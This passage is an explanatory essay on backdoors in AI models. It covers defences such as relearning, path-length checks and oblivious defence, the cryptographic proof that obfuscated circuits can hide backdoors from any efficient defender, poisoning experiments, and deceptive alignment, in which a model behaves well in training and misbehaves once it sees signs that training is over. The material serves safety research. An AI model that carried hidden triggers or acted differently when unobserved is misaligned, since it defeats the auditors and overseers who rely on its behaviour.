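A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost normally on everything else. The two-space indent that unlocked Oak's hacking ability in the UK exercise worked similarly. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes an earlier result in which an attacker uses cryptography to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model.

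However, a verifier may not need to find the backdoor in advance if she can recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. Both players know which *class* of functions the model comes from, such as all decision trees below a certain size. Each function outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class, and how likely each input is.
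2. Chance selects one input as the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. She sees the function's complete description and has to say which pair she has.

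A defender who guesses wins half the time, and she has a chance of doing better only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and she could not tell from the functions which one it was.

### Relearning the function

The defender can train a replacement function on random inputs labeled with the suspect function's answers. If the two functions disagree on the input she was given, she flags that input as a trigger.

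Suppose f and f* differ on one input in a million, and she uses 10,000 examples. The chance that any of them falls where the functions differ is about:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

So even if she has the backdoored function, her examples almost certainly have the labels the original would have given, and her new function will resemble the original. It may make some mistakes, but because the trigger was random, it is no more likely to be wrong on the trigger than on any other input. She repeats the process with new examples and takes a majority vote, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky sample.

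Christiano and colleagues prove that this defence is efficient for any class that can be learned efficiently, provided the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A rarer trigger makes the defence easier, because the random examples are more likely to miss it.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. ARC notes that for neural networks d is similar to the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion, although learning often works better in practice than such bounds imply.

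Some classes have a much faster defence. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If every input is equally likely, a random input has a 1 in 2^k chance of following a particular path of k questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, it therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep.

Now suppose the backdoored tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2^60. If the trigger follows a path of *a* questions in the original tree and *b* questions in the backdoored one, the trees also disagree on every other input that follows both paths. That is at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*), so *a* + *b* must be at least 60. *a* is almost certainly below 30, in which case *b* must be above 30. The defender only has to count the questions on the path followed by the input she was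 given, and flag the input if there are more than 30.

Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. It is the closest thing in their paper to reading a model's activations. They give few other examples, and they show that a similar idea for logical formulas, which looks for unusual patterns inside the calculation, can fail when the attacker rewrites the formula.

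### When the defender can read everything and still lose

The defender's advantage disappears for *Boolean circuits*, networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially whatever a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size.

One assumption is that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An attacker can use them to build a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can also "puncture" the key at one input, so that it gives no usable information about the answer for that input but still gives the right answer for every other.

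The other assumption is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This scrambles a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied assumptions.

The proof compares three scrambled programs:

- Program A uses the full key to answer every input. This is the original function.
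- Program B uses the punctured key, with the correct answer for the trigger stored separately.
- Program C is the same as B, except that the stored answer is wrong. This is the backdoored function.

A and B give the same answer to every input, so the scrambling makes them indistinguishable. B and C differ only in the stored answer, and someone with just the punctured key can't tell whether that answer is correct. The defender therefore can't distinguish A from C either. She can read every gate and knows which input to suspect, but she can't do meaningfully better than a coin toss. Relearning doesn't help, because the answers look random and examples from other inputs can't be used to predict the answer to this one.

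### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if she can make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

One of their methods works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender estimates the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to two other inputs, without using its answer to the suspicious one. She picks the two so that they lie on a straight line with the suspicious input and each is completely random on its own. Suppose they are 4 and 6 units away on the same side, and the model's answers are 20 and 26. The answer falls by 3 for each unit closer, so the estimate for the suspicious input is 20 − 12 = 8. She repeats this with other pairs and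 takes the median. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on and around a chosen input, but he can't corrupt its answers on most random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

The defender doesn't have to trust the attacker, because she can check the model's average accuracy with random samples, but she does have to know that the correct answers have a simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to the questions people ask a chatbot have such a structure. Even for linear functions, the basic method magnifies errors. When each input consists of 1,000 numbers, it guarantees a final error below 0.1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs.

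This result is consistent with the one about circuits because the two rest on different assumptions and set different goals. In the game, the attacker can choose an original function that looks random, and the defender has to determine exactly what it would have output. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over the correct answers, and they require only a replacement that is accurate on average and essentially unaffected by any backdoor.

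### From the worst case to ordinary training

ARC studies backdoors partly as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly when it finds signs that training is over. Those signs act as the trigger, but ordinary training replaces the attacker, which weakens both the defence and the attack.

The relearning defence depends on the trigger being random. A deceptive model would instead choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and a new model trained in a similar way might learn the same reasoning. Alignment Research Center therefore considers the defence unlikely to carry over to deceptive models. It also thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a scrambled program with a punctured key. But trained networks are still hard to read, so it takes seriously the possibility of obfuscation in a looser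 sense. The circuit theorem shows that some networks could defeat every efficient defender, but not how often training produces them.

The argument about reporters has a similar limit. It shows that matching human labels can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would produce a human simulator. Networks might learn direct translation most easily. Researchers can test this on a small scale by withholding facts from the people or models that write the labels, then checking the reporter's answers against those facts. If the answers match, that would be encouraging evidence about that model, but weaker evidence about a future model that knows things the researchers don't.

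Theory is also somewhat reassuring about backdoors that an attacker plants only by mislabelling training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor this way only if the model can learn the trigger rule from the mislabelled examples, in which case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by the same training procedure.

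Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one number in a secret position, attackers planted it with 86–94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither attackers nor defenders did better than chance. The attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

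The defenders in this test received labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing method for finding triggers. This worked when the trigger combined a few strings, but most runs failed when it combined ten. The proof doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, so it helps most when the developer is honest and someone else has tampered with the data.

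Records of how a model was made could help in either case. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could compute the correct answer for the suspicious input and compare. ARC suggests that information about training might similarly expose a deceptive model whose finished weights are too hard to interpret. The audit of the model with a planted objective is a similar case in practice, because the model's training documents described the biases it had learned to exploit. Even with a perfect view of the deployed model, a verifier would still need the developer to have kept such records, and she would need some way to check that they were genuine.
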